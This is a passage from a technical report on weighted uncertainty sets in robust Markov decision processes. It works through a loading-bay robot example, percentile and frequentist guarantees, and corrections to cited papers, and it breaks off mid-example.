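The Wasserstein distance is a softer alternative to a fixed list. It weights each unit of probability that nature moves by how far it moves, so nature can still shift probability to a distant hazard, but doing so uses more of the uncertainty set's radius. The weighted L1 norm is a special case in which the distance between two different successors is the sum of their set weights.

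### Weights on an uncertain reward

Sometimes the planner knows how likely a bad outcome is but not how bad it would be. In Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, the transition probabilities are known and nature chooses the reward function. One radius α covers the whole function, so nature can concentrate its changes on a few states and actions. With weights, the set is

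{ r : ( Σ_{s,a} w(s,a) · |r(s,a) − r₀(s,a)|^p )^{1/p} ≤ α },

where r₀ is the nominal reward and p is at least 1. (This p is an exponent, not a probability.)

The effect on a policy depends on where it goes. Let d(s,a) be the policy's visit frequency, meaning the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is Σ d(s,a) r(s,a). If x = r − r₀ is nature's change to the reward, nature makes Σ d(s,a) x(s,a) as low as possible. Two substitutions remove the weights from the constraint:

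x̂(s,a) = w(s,a)^{1/p} · x(s,a)
d̂(s,a) = d(s,a) / w(s,a)^{1/p}

The products are unchanged, so Σ d x = Σ d̂ x̂, and the constraint becomes ‖x̂‖_p ≤ α. Hölder's inequality then gives

Σ d̂ x̂ ≥ −‖d̂‖_q · ‖x̂‖_p ≥ −α ‖d̂‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Nature can reach this bound by lowering the rewards in the right proportions. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the change that does so is

x(s,a) = −α · w(s,a)^{−1/p} · ( d̂(s,a) / ‖d̂‖_q )^{q−1}.

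The robust return is therefore

nominal return − α · ‖ d / w^{1/p} ‖_q.

Gadot and colleagues give this formula for the return. (Their expression for the worst-case reward omits the factor w^{−1/p}.)

Take p = q = 2 and α = 1, and compare two policies. The first makes 4 discounted visits to the bay and 3 to the corridor, and the second makes all 7 to the corridor. With uniform weights, the first policy loses √(4² + 3²) = 5 and the second loses 7. Nature does the most damage by lowering rewards that the policy collects often, so spreading visits out reduces the worst-case loss under this set, even if some of them go to the bay. Reducing the bay's weight to 0.25 doubles its contribution. The first policy then loses √(8² + 3²) ≈ 8.5 and the second still loses 7, so the policy that avoids the bay now has the smaller penalty.

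As p increases, w^{1/p} approaches 1 and the weights have less effect, until in the limit they have none. The weighted L∞ norm used earlier for transition probabilities avoids this because its weights multiply the changes directly.

If a reward has a weight of zero, there is no limit to how low it can fall in the worst case. Any policy that might visit that state and action then has a worst-case return of minus infinity, because the formula divides the visit frequency by a number approaching zero. A zero weight on an action therefore forbids it, however unlikely the policy is to reach it. Gadot and colleagues also assume that the process may start in any state, so a zero weight on every action in one state would give every policy a return of minus infinity, and the planner could not compare them. They rule this out by requiring positive weights. Zero weights on transition probabilities do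 limited damage because probabilities cannot exceed 1, and in the robot example a zero weight on the hazard only doubled the loss.

Gadot and colleagues present weights as an extension in an appendix. Their main experiments use unweighted sets, so they do not show whether weighting dangerous states helps in practice.

### Weights compared with a heavier penalty

Weighting reward uncertainty toward a hazard can have the same effect as simply lowering the hazard's reward. Gadot and colleagues report that if each state and action has its own uncertainty radius α(s,a), the return falls by Σ d(s,a) α(s,a). Subtracting α(s,a) from each reward in an ordinary planner gives the same result.

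For transition probabilities they differ. Lowering the hazard's value from −100 to −166 with uniform weights produces the same loss as lowering its weight to 0.25, since 0.05 × 176 = 8.8. But it also changes the nominal value:

| Design | Nominal value | Loss at ψ = 0.1 | Worst-case value | Robot crosses if the budget is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights, hazard worth −100 | 3.25 | 5.5 | −2.25 | 0.059 |
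| Hazard weight 0.25, hazard worth −100 | 3.25 | 8.8 | −5.55 | 0.037 |
| Uniform weights, hazard worth −166 | −0.05 | 8.8 | −8.85 | never |

The weight's effect depends on uncertainty about the model, so it shrinks as the planner collects data and reduces the budget. The robot starts to cross once the budget falls below 0.037. The penalty, by contrast, still applies when the budget is zero, so the robot does not cross even if the collision rate is known to be exactly 5 per cent.

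Whether to change the collision penalty or weight the uncertainty depends on what was wrong with the original problem. If −100 understated the harm of a collision, the planner should correct that value, because adjusting the weight instead would leave the mistake in place whenever the data are good. If −100 was fair and the doubt is about the 5 per cent, a larger penalty makes the robot too timid in places where the risk is well understood. Weights also cannot express the view that a known 5 per cent chance of hitting someone is unacceptable, which requires a different objective or a constraint.

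### Hazards that nobody has labelled

Low weights depend on a list of dangerous successors, and such lists are rarely complete. With four successors, uniform weights of 1 and a budget of 0.1, nature can move 0.050 of probability into any hazard. Now lower the weight of one hazard to 0.25 and normalise as before, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 4. The ordinary weights rise to about 1.14, and nature can move less into a hazard that is missing from the list:

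| Labelled hazards among four successors | Possible shift into a labelled hazard | Possible shift into an unlabelled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.050 |
| One | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| Two | 0.058 | 0.036 |

Labelling one successor has less effect when there are more successors. With ten successors, labelling one reduces the possible shift into an unlabelled hazard only to about 0.048.

The planner could skip the rescaling. Nature could then still move 0.050 of probability into an unlabelled hazard and 0.080 into the labelled one, but the uncertainty set would be larger and the plan more pessimistic.

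A missing label can also distort the choice between actions. Suppose the loading bay's neutral state is split into two equally likely halves, so that crossing has four successors. Suppose also that a second crossing has the same probabilities and values, but only the first crossing's hazard is labeled. With a budget of 0.05 and rescaled weights, the first crossing's worst-case value is 3.25 − 3.85 = −0.60 and the second's is 3.25 − 2.75 = 0.50. The robot therefore rejects the crossing with the known hazard and takes the equally dangerous one that nobody examined. Without rescaling, the gap widens because the first crossing's value drops to −1.15 while the second's stays at 0.50.

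Assigning larger budgets to dangerous current states requires less detailed labelling. Someone has to know that crossings are risky but does not have to list everything that could go wrong there, because the extra budget covers labelled and unlabelled successors alike. But if the reward function treats an unlabelled hazard as harmless, moving probability there does not lower the expected value, and none of the four designs will protect against it.

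### Who sets the weights, and on what grounds?

The severity of an outcome is a poor reason to lower its weight, because the value already accounts for severity. A low weight means that the estimate of the hazard's probability could be further off than the other probability estimates.

Sampling error alone does not usually support that claim. With 100 observed crossings, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points for the goal and 2.2 for the hazard. The hazard's error is larger relative to its probability but smaller in absolute terms. These norms measure absolute error, so on this basis the hazard should have the higher weight. Weights fitted to data to give the best guarantee can also be higher for the bad outcome.

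Justifying a low hazard weight therefore requires information that the sample does not contain. Perhaps the trial crossings took place in daylight with trained staff around, or drivers did not report every near miss. Loading bay workers are more likely to know this than the people who fit the model. They may not be able to say whether a weight should be 0.25 or 0.43, but they can say whether a collision rate of 13 per cent is conceivable, and the formula for κ converts their answer into a weight. Stating the assumption as a probability also helps outside reviewers check that the developer did not choose the weights to make the robot cross.

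The size of the uncertainty set can also be based on how much models disagree. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds the set from several candidate models, for instance one for each possible pattern of demand. The set is small where the candidates nearly agree and larger where they differ, so nobody has to choose a radius by hand. Ganguly and Křetínský's entropy rule similarly replaces a fixed budget with a measure of what the agent does not know, although someone still has to choose β. Both approaches depend on the list of candidates. If every candidate underestimates the collision rate, they may agree closely and produce a small set around an incorrect estimate.

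## Can weights be chosen from data without losing the guarantee?

A planner can fit set weights to data and still obtain a valid guarantee, as long as it recomputes the budget afterwards. A safety engineer lowers a hazard's weight so that the plan allows for a larger error there. Fitted weights are instead meant to raise the return that the planner can guarantee, often by giving the hazard a higher weight. Russel and colleagues proposed the method at a workshop in 2019, and Behzadian and colleagues developed it further in 2021.

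### The percentile criterion

Suppose that the planner starts from a prior distribution over transition models and updates it with data to get a posterior distribution. Each model P gives a policy π a return R(π, P), so uncertainty about the model makes the return uncertain too. The percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest return that can be guaranteed with a stated confidence 1 − δ:

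max_π max { y : Pr[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ }

With δ = 0.05, the chosen policy has a 95 per cent chance of returning at least the optimal value, y\*. Setting δ to 0.5 would maximise the median return, and setting it to 0 would maximise the worst-case return. The probability is only over which model is true, because R is already an average over runs.

One of Behzadian and colleagues' examples is small enough to solve exactly. A single action leads to one of three final states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over probability vectors, with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so the states have mean probabilities of about 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048. The return is 0.25 − 1.25q, where q is the probability of the bad state. Under this posterior, q exceeds a number x with probability (1 − x)²⁰, so q is at most 0.077 with 80 per cent confidence.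 This gives y\* = 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077 ≈ 0.153 for δ = 0.2.

Larger problems have no such shortcut. Behzadian and colleagues cite a proof by Delage and Mannor (2010) that optimising the criterion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. They use a robust MDP as an approximation.

### From coverage to a guarantee

The approximation rests on coverage, the probability that the uncertainty set contains the true model. Write π̂ for the policy that solves the robust MDP and ρ̂ for its worst-case return. If coverage is at least 1 − δ, then

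Pr[ ρ̂ ≤ R(π̂, P) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The worst-case return is a valid lower bound on the true return whenever the set contains the true model for all states and actions at once. This is true for a set of any shape, so it applies to weighted sets as well as uniform ones.

A guarantee can be valid and still be far too low. The second theorem in Behzadian and colleagues limits how much of the achievable guarantee the robust planner gives up. Let z list the values of the successors (reward plus discounted future value) under the robust solution. The span of the set at one state and action is the largest difference in expected value between two of its models:

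span(s,a) = max { (p₁ − p₂)ᵀz : p₁ and p₂ are in U(s,a) }

Under the same coverage condition,

0 ≤ y\* − ρ̂ ≤ max_{s,a} span(s,a) / (1 − γ).

To see why, suppose the true model is in the set. At each step, the best action under the true model can be worth at most one span more than the robust planner assumed. These differences add up to at most span · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = span / (1 − γ). The true model is in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, so with at least that probability, no policy returns more than ρ̂ + span / (1 − γ). If y\* were higher than this bound, some policy would exceed the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument requires δ < 0.5, so both events would have probability above one half and would have to overlap, which is impossible.

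The bound is often too loose to be useful as a number. With a uniform budget of 0.1, the robot's value for crossing the loading bay can fall or rise by 5.5, so the span is 11. If γ is 0.9 and no other state has a larger span, the bound is 110, which is the entire gap between the goal and the hazard. The bound is still useful for comparing the shapes of uncertainty sets, because the span depends only on a set's extent in the direction of z and can differ greatly between two sets with equal coverage and volume.

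### Weights that shrink the span

Behzadian and colleagues build the uncertainty set in four steps:

1. Solve the ordinary MDP for the mean model, and use its value function to compute z for every state and action.
2. Find the smallest budget that gives the required coverage with uniform weights.
3. Choose the weights that minimise an upper bound on the span at that budget, with the sum of their squares fixed at 1.
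4. Keep these weights and find the smallest budget that restores coverage.

The planner then solves the robust MDP with the resulting set. The procedure is a heuristic because the weights depend on the values from the ordinary solution, while the theorem concerns the values from the robust solution. The first theorem still applies because it requires only coverage.

The bound in step 3 is 2ψ · ‖z − λ1‖_dual, twice the bound on the loss derived earlier from the dual norm. Write b_i = |z_i − λ| for the distance of successor i's value from a fixed reference value λ. For an L1 set, the planner has to minimise the largest of the ratios b_i / w_i. If one ratio were larger than the rest, the planner could lower it by raising that weight a little and reducing the others. At the optimum all the ratios are therefore equal, and

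w_i is proportional to |z_i − λ|.

For an L∞ set, the planner minimises the sum of the ratios. Setting the derivative with respect to each w_i to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint on the squares, makes b_i / w_i² proportional to w_i. Hence

w_i is proportional to |z_i − λ|^(1/3).

The provisional budget from step 2 does not affect these formulas, because the budget multiplies the bound by the same factor whatever the weights. For λ, the method uses the value that would be best under uniform weights, which is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values for an L1 set and the median for an L∞ set.

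The 2021 paper uses q for two different norms, which makes it confusing to tell which formula belongs to which set. Its weight-fitting algorithm labels the two cases by the dual norm, so "q = 1" produces the cube-root weights for an L∞ set, but in its budget algorithm q is the norm of the set itself. Russel and colleagues label both cases by the set, as this report does.

For the robot at the loading bay, with values of 10, 5 and −100, the two rules give very different weights:

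| | Goal | Neutral | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 set: distance from λ = −45 | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| L1 set: fitted weight | 0.595 | 0.541 | 0.595 |
| L∞ set: distance from λ = 5 | 5 | 0 | 105 |
| L∞ set: fitted weight | 0.341 | 0 | 0.940 |

The L1 weights are almost uniform because the goal is as far above the midpoint as the hazard is below it. The L∞ rule measures from the median, which makes the hazard the only extreme value and gives it nearly three times the goal's weight. The neutral state gets a weight of zero because its value is the median. With an odd number of successors, at least one always has the median value and so gets zero weight. The paper elsewhere requires positive weights, so an implementation would need a small minimum weight.

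The contrast is sharper in the three-state example. When the successors have only two distinct values, both are equally far from the midpoint, so the L1 rule always returns uniform weights. The L∞ rule puts all the weight on the bad state. With 80 per cent coverage, uniform weights guarantee a return of about zero, while the L∞ rule guarantees about 0.135, fairly close to the exact optimum of 0.153.

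Behzadian and colleagues report different guarantees for this example, −0.06 with uniform weights and 0.16 with weights proportional to (0.25, 0.25, 1). Those weights correspond to λ = 0, not to the midpoint or the median. The printed budgets of 0.1 do not produce the printed returns either. They give about 0.08 for both sets under the L1 norm, and about −0.03 and 0.06 under the L∞ norm. A guarantee of 0.16 is also slightly above y\*, which is impossible for a set with the stated coverage, although sampling error in a simulation could explain an excess this small. Even with these corrections, the example shows that the shape of the set matters.

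### Why the budget has to be recomputed

Fitted weights tighten the set most where an error would do the most harm. They therefore give a high weight to a hazard with an extreme value, whereas a safety engineer would choose a low weight to allow for larger errors in the hazard's probability. If the planner stopped after step 3, it could raise its guarantee by assuming that this probability was known more accurately than it is.

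Step 4 prevents this by requiring the recomputed set to contain the true model with probability 1 − δ, so a narrower limit on one successor requires wider limits on others. The planner allows larger errors where they do little harm and narrows the limit on the hazard only as far as the data support. Fixing the sum of the squared weights does not ensure this coverage. Russel (2021), in *Learning to Act with Robustness*, derives that rule from a bound on the sampling error by two approximations and emphasises that the result is not itself a bound.

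The guarantee then depends on the posterior or the sampling assumptions being right, and a fitted set can have less slack if they are wrong. In the three-state example, the uniform set allows the bad state's probability to reach about 0.20, while the fitted L∞ set allows only about 0.09. Suppose the data came from unusually quiet days and the true probability is 0.15. The true return is then about 0.06, so the uniform set's guarantee of about zero still holds, but the fitted set's guarantee of 0.135 fails.

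### Setting the budget from a posterior

In the Bayesian version, the planner draws n complete transition models from the posterior and uses their average as the nominal model. For each state and action, it computes the weighted distance of every draw from the average and sorts the distances. The budget is the distance at position

⌈ (1 − δ / (S·A)) · n ⌉

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The resulting set is called a credible region, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence region. Dividing δ by S·A is a union bound: if each state and action has a failure probability of at most δ/(S·A), the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. For 6 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, each set has to contain about 99.6 per cent of the posterior. Behzadian and colleagues note that this becomes impractical when there are many states and actions.

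The weights can depend on the data here without affecting the guarantee. Once the planner has conditioned on the data, the posterior is fixed, so weights computed from the posterior are fixed too.

The guarantee requires enough posterior draws, and the 20 given in the appendix of the 2021 paper are too few to estimate a 99.6 per cent quantile. With 20 draws, the formula selects the largest distance, which on average covers only 20/21 of the posterior, or about 95 per cent, at one state and action. With six independent uncertain state-action pairs, the expected joint coverage would be about 75 per cent instead of 95. The experiments may not have followed this description exactly. For RiverSwim, a test problem with 6 states and 2 actions, the formula selects the largest distance at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, yet the guarantees reported for uniform L1 sets differ, at 33,887 and 25,252. The experiments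 must have used more draws, separate draws for each setting or a different quantile.

### Setting the budget without a prior

A planner without a credible prior can use a frequentist guarantee. The true model is then a fixed unknown, and the 95 per cent refers to the datasets that it could have produced. Russel and colleagues derive bounds for weighted sets from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded observations can stray from its mean. With n observations of one state and action, the probability that the true distribution lies outside a weighted L∞ set is at most

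2 Σ_i exp( −2nψ² / w_i² ).

For a weighted L1 set, with the weights sorted from highest to lowest, it is at most

2 Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} 2^{S−i} exp( −nψ² / (2w_i²) ).

The powers of 2 count groups of successors, because many small errors in the same direction can add up to a large L1 distance. To cover the whole model, the planner multiplies the bound by S·A and increases ψ until the result is no larger than δ. No formula gives ψ directly, but the bound falls steadily as ψ grows, so bisection finds ψ quickly.

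The 2021 paper reverses the inequality in the condition. It requires δ to be at most the bound on the failure probability, which even a budget of zero would satisfy. The plain probability inequalities in the 2019 paper and the 2021 appendix have the correct direction.

Take the robot's crossing, with 100 observations, three successors, a single state and action, and δ = 0.05. For an L∞ set, ψ / w_i is the half-width of successor i's interval, so the condition becomes

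2 · [ exp(−200h₁²) + exp(−200h₂²) + exp(−200h₃²) ] ≤ 0.05.

If all three half-widths are equal, each is 0.155. Narrowing the hazard's half-width to 0.140 uses more of the permitted failure probability, so the other two must widen to 0.173. The table compares these choices with the cube-root weights.

| Weights | Goal's half-width | Neutral's half-width | Hazard's half-width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
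| Equal | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 17.0 |
| Higher weight on hazard | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.140 | 15.6 |
| Cube-root rule | 0.375 | no limit | 0.136 | 16.1 |

Under equal half-widths, nature moves 0.155 of probability from the goal to the hazard, for a loss of 0.155 × 110. In the second row, it takes 0.173 from the goal but can add only 0.140 to the hazard, so the other 0.033 goes to the neutral state. The cube-root rule does better than equal half-widths but worse than the second row. It minimises a bound that leaves out the change in the budget in step 4.

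The table also shows what happens without step 4. If the planner narrowed the hazard's interval to 0.140 and left the other two at 0.155, the bound on the failure probability would rise from 5 to 7.3 per cent. If it adopted the cube-root weights and kept the normalised budget from the uniform set, the bound would be 33 per cent.

No choice of weights helps much here. Even if the entire permitted failure probability were assigned to the hazard, its half-width would be at least 0.136 and the loss at least about 15.3. Crossing has a nominal value of 3.25, so the robust planner waits in every case. If the estimates stayed the same as data accumulated, the robot would start to cross after about 2,740 observed crossings with equal half-widths, or about 2,290 with the second row's weights.

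For L1 sets, the gain disappears. With uniform weights, the L1 bound allows nature to move 0.166 of probability, for a loss of 18.2. The fitted weights appear to reduce the loss by 3 per cent with the same budget, but recomputing the budget brings it back to 18.2.

A better statistical bound would help more than better weights. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, but an event with a probability near 5 per cent has much lower variance. With the same share of the failure probability, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 13 per cent on the collision rate, compared with 20.5 per cent for Hoeffding with equal half-widths. Using exact intervals for all three successors roughly halves the loss.

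Behzadian and colleagues also derive a weighted L1 bound from Bernstein's inequality, which can give tighter bounds when variance is low. But they substitute the largest possible variance, which makes the exponent −3nψ² / (6w_i² + 4ψw_i). Hoeffding's exponent can be written as −3nψ² / (6w_i²), so their Bernstein bound is never tighter than the Hoeffding bound, although the paper presents it as an improvement.

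### Using the same data twice

The frequentist bounds assume that the weights do not depend on the data used to set the budget. This holds in the robot's one-step problem because the values of the three outcomes are given in advance. In a longer problem, the values come from solving an estimated model, so its sampling errors affect the weights. A planner that fits the weights and budget to the same dataset could favour an uncertainty set whose shape makes the data look more precise than they are.

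Behzadian and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets. They add that reusing one dataset in their experiments "does compromise the percentile guarantees". That sentence begins with "However", which suggests that a "not" is missing, but the conference version and the preprint have the same wording. Either way, the theorem does not cover reuse, and a few experiments could not show that reuse is safe in general.

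Splitting the data widens the intervals, because half-widths shrink with the square root of the number of observations. Setting aside half of the data makes every interval 41 per cent wider. In the robot's L∞ example, the best possible weights reduce the loss by only about 10 per cent, so the planner could use at most 19 of its 100 observations for fitting before the wider intervals outweighed that reduction. Weights based on an older dataset, a simulator or an expert's rough ranking of outcomes don't require a split. Step 4 still provides coverage even if these weights are poor.

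### Results on five test problems

Behzadian and colleagues tested the method on five small problems. In RiverSwim, an agent decides whether to swim against a current towards a large reward. In machine replacement, it decides when to repair a deteriorating device, and in the population problem, it decides when to control an invasive species. In the inventory problem, it decides how much stock to order. In cart-pole, it balances a pole on a moving cart, with the continuous states grouped into 200 cells. The simulated dataset contained 20 observations for each state and action.

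The table shows normalised loss for L1 sets at δ = 0.05. This loss is the ordinary planner's return under the mean model minus the guaranteed return, divided by the absolute value of the return under the mean model. Lower is better, but zero may be impossible because the return under the mean model can exceed the best possible guarantee.

| Problem | Bayesian, uniform | Bayesian, fitted | Frequentist, uniform | Frequentist, fitted |
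|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Fitted weights reduce the loss by a geometric mean factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one. The paper gives these as overall figures, but they match only the L1 results. For L∞ sets, the same calculation gives 2.3 and 1.5. Without machine replacement, the frequentist L1 factor drops from 1.6 to about 1.13.

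The best Bayesian result, for cart-pole, is doubtful because the appendix and the main table disagree. In the appendix, the guaranteed return rises from 3.82 to 8.25 and the return under the mean model is 11.11, which implies losses of 0.66 and 0.26. The main table lists 0.77 and 0.12. Using the appendix's returns for all five problems lowers the average Bayesian factor from 2.8 to 2.3.

The frequentist results for large problems are probably weak because the budget grows with the number of successor states. Russel and colleagues give the standard budget for a uniform L1 set as √( (2/n) · log(S·A·2^S / δ) ). For cart-pole, with 200 states, 2 actions and 20 observations, this is about 3.8. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in L1 distance, so the set would contain every distribution, whatever the data. Restricting the sum to states that can actually follow would shrink the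 budget, but it would still grow with the number of those states.

The experiments also included a second way to fit L1 weights, which uses a numerical solver to optimise λ and the weights together. (The optimal λ is the mean of the values, since the bound becomes proportional to the square root of Σ(z_i − λ)².) This method gives a tighter bound on the span before recalibration, but its guarantees were lower than those of the simple formula in all 20 reported comparisons. As in the robot's example, a tighter bound in step 3 did not reliably lead to a better guarantee after step 4.

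Other runs support the finding that fitted weights can raise guarantees. Russel reports results for four of the problems, using 100 observations per state and action and 10,000 posterior draws. At 95 per cent confidence, fitting Bayesian L1 weights raised the guarantee from 1,152 to 15,814 in RiverSwim, where the best policy for the true model earns 56,687. The guarantee also rose from 291 to 414 in the inventory problem, where the best policy earns 550, and from 40.5 to 47.3 in cart-pole, where the best policy earns 51. In RiverSwim with the Hoeffding bounds, however, fitting left the L1 guarantee at 490 but raised the L∞ guarantee from 490 to 4,183.

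The choice of norm also depends on the values. Russel and colleagues found that L∞ sets could outperform L1 sets in a one-step test with values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and −5. Many safety problems resemble this case because they have one disastrous outcome among ordinary ones. Russel and colleagues also state that weighted sets beat unweighted ones in every instance of their one-step tests. But their L1 formula returns uniform weights when there are only two distinct values, as in this test, so the code may have used a different λ.

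All these figures measure guaranteed return. A guarantee can rise because the planner found a better policy or because it evaluated the same policy less pessimistically, and the tables do not separate the two. At the loading bay, the cube-root weights raise the guaranteed value of crossing from −13.8 to −12.9, but the robot waits either way. The tables also don't include how often disasters occurred, so we can't tell from them whether fitted weights reduce harm.

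### Guarantees without full coverage

Coverage is sufficient for a valid guarantee but not necessary. In the three-state example, an uncertainty set could contain a single model, in which the bad state has probability 0.077. The true model almost certainly differs from it, so coverage is zero. The model's return of 0.153 is still a valid lower bound with 80 per cent confidence, because the true probability of the bad state is at most 0.077 in 80 per cent of cases. The symmetric L∞ set guaranteed only 0.135 because part of its permitted failure probability was allocated to models in which the bad state is unusually rare, and the lower bound would hold even if the set missed those models.

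*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) turns this observation into an algorithm. For a given value function and each state and action, the algorithm computes the expected next value that the true model exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(S·A). The uncertainty set only has to include some model whose expected next value is no higher than this. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate value functions and builds the smallest L1 ball that meets this requirement for all of them, choosing both its centre and its size. It then solves the robust MDP. If the uncertainty set does not meet the requirement for the resulting value function, the algorithm adds that function to the list and repeats. Because this process might never end, the implementation switches to ordinary credible regions after 100 rounds.

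A Bayesian uncertainty set can be smaller than an ordinary credible region, which protects every policy and every value function at once. The planner needs protection only for the robust value function it computes, which is fixed once the data are given. This argument fails for frequentist guarantees because the value function changes from one possible dataset to the next.

In Russel and Petrik's tests with 1,000 posterior draws per state and action, the new sets gave tighter guarantees than credible regions, which gave tighter guarantees than Hoeffding sets. On RiverSwim with an uninformative prior, credible regions were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets, while the new sets were much better. None of the robust methods violated its guarantee in the RiverSwim or population tests, although the stated confidence levels allowed some failures, so even the smaller sets were more cautious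 than they needed to be.

The smaller sets are less useful for checking policies other than the one they were built for. With an ordinary credible region, a safety reviewer can compute a valid lower bound for a competing policy, such as one that always waits at the loading bay. A set built by the new algorithm gives a guarantee only for the policy the algorithm returned, so the reviewer would have to build a new set for each alternative.

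## How do weighted norms enter the analysis of the robust Bellman equation?

After fixing the uncertainty set, a planner must solve the robust Bellman equation, where weighted norms appear in two places. The set weights are part of the Bellman update and determine how much the worst-case transition probabilities can lower the value. The error weights appear only in proofs that repeated updates converge, where they rescale the distance between the current value estimate and the solution.

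### The worst case as a penalty

Suppose that rewards depend only on the current state and action, and that the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular with a norm ball of budget ψ(s,a) at each state and action. The weighted spread of the values is the dual-norm term from the earlier lower bound on the worst case:

κ_w(v) = min_λ ‖v − λ1‖_dual

Where that bound is exact, the robust Bellman operator T is the ordinary update minus a penalty:

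(Tv)(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p̄(s′) v(s′) − γ ψ(s,a) κ_w(v) ]

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for unweighted norms. Adding set weights changes only the spread:

| Norm of the set | Spread without weights | Spread with set weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | half the gap between the highest and lowest value | min_λ max_i \|v_i − λ\| / w_i |
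| L2 | √ Σ_i (v_i − mean)² | min_λ √ Σ_i (v_i − λ)² / w_i² |
| L∞ | sum of the upper half of the values minus sum of the lower half | min_λ Σ_i \|v_i − λ\| / w_i |

The weighted L2 norm of a change y is √(Σ w_i² y_i²). As in the earlier bound, its dual norm replaces each uncertainty-set weight w_i with 1/w_i.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) had already shown that a ball in any norm produces a penalty equal to its radius times a dual norm. However, its sets do not require the changes in probability to sum to zero, so the penalty depends on the size of the values and not on their spread. For the robot at the loading bay, with values of 10, 5 and −100 and a budget of 0.1, such an L1 set gives a penalty of 0.1 × 100 = 10 instead of 5.5. Adding 1,000 to all three values should make no difference to the risk, but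 it would raise the penalty to 101. Kumar and colleagues call the setting unrealistic because it includes models whose probabilities do not sum to one.

### One budget for the whole model changes no decisions

The penalty form has a consequence that is easy to miss. The spread κ_w(v) covers all states in the model, so if every state and action has the same set weights and the same budget ψ, the penalty is the same number everywhere. Let v₀ be the solution of the ordinary Bellman equation. Subtracting a constant c from every value leaves the spread unchanged, and the robust equation holds for v₀ − c when

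c = γ ψ κ_w(v₀) / (1 − γ).

Every state loses the same amount of value, and the robust planner chooses the same actions as the ordinary planner, much as the contamination set only shortened the planner's horizon. Unequal set weights do not change the plan either if they are the same at every state and action. The robot at the loading bay switches to waiting only because crossing has uncertainty and waiting has none.

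For set weights to influence decisions through this formula, either the weights or the budgets must differ between states or actions. Restricting which successors nature may reach also works. Kumar and colleagues do this with "forbidden transitions", where a successor with zero nominal probability keeps zero probability in every model. The spread then covers only the successors that the action can lead to, and it's small in a safe corridor and large next to a hazard. An earlier version, *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022), attached the forbidden list to the state alone, so nature can still reach the hazard when the robot waits. Hwang and Hong's neighbour sets have the same drawback.

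### When the formula allows negative probabilities

Kumar and colleagues assume a budget small enough that the worst-case change leaves no probability negative, the same condition under which the earlier bound was exact. Implementations usually ignore this condition, as Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They note that the resulting larger uncertainty set may include absurd models and make policies needlessly conservative, but they consider it suitable for learning without an explicit model.

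Excess caution is not the only risk, because the iteration itself can fail. Take a broken-down state that always returns to itself and earns −1 per step, with γ = 0.99, so that its value is −100. A second state has a value of 0 and no uncertainty. With a uniform L1 budget of 0.1 at the broken-down state, nature has nothing to gain, since all the probability is already on the worst outcome. The penalty formula nevertheless subtracts 0.1 times half the gap between the two values, and the update becomes

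v ← −1 + 0.99 · (v + 0.05v) = −1 + 1.0395v.

Starting from zero, the guesses are −1, −2.04, −3.12 and so on, diverging to minus infinity. This happens because the formula assigns probability 1.05 to the broken-down state and −0.05 to the other state. A list of forbidden transitions fixes this example, but it doesn't help if the broken-down state has a 1 per cent chance of recovery. Nature can then remove at most 0.01 from the probability of the good outcome, but the formula still removes 0.05, so the guesses still diverge.

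Low set weights make the failure more likely because they let the formula shift more probability. The remedy is to solve the inner minimisation exactly wherever the formula would remove more probability from a successor state than that state has.

### Sharing a budget among actions

For an s-rectangular set, nature divides one budget ψ(s) among all the actions in a state. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a), a change y(s′,a) lowers the expected next value by π(a) · y(s′,a) · v(s′), so changes to rarely used actions do little damage. Nature therefore faces a table of entries π(a) · (v(s′) − λ). For the usual Lp norms, the norm of such a table is the norm of π times the norm of v − λ1, which gives

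(T^π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p̄(s′) v(s′) ] − γ ψ(s) κ_w(v) ‖π‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here p̄ is the nominal model for action a, and p in the last condition is the exponent of the set's norm. Kumar and colleagues derive the unweighted version. The two factors still separate when the set weights depend only on the successor state. If the weights also depend on the action, each action has its own spread and the factors no longer separate.

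For an L1 set, ‖π‖_q is the probability of the most likely action. A policy that always takes the same action has a norm of 1, and an even split between two actions has a norm of one half. Suppose that the robot can use either of two crossings with the same three outcomes. The first has the familiar probabilities (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and a nominal value of 3.25. The second has probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and a nominal value of 2.25. With a shared budget of 0.1, the full penalty is 5.5:

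- Always using the first crossing is worth 3.25 − 5.5 = −2.25.
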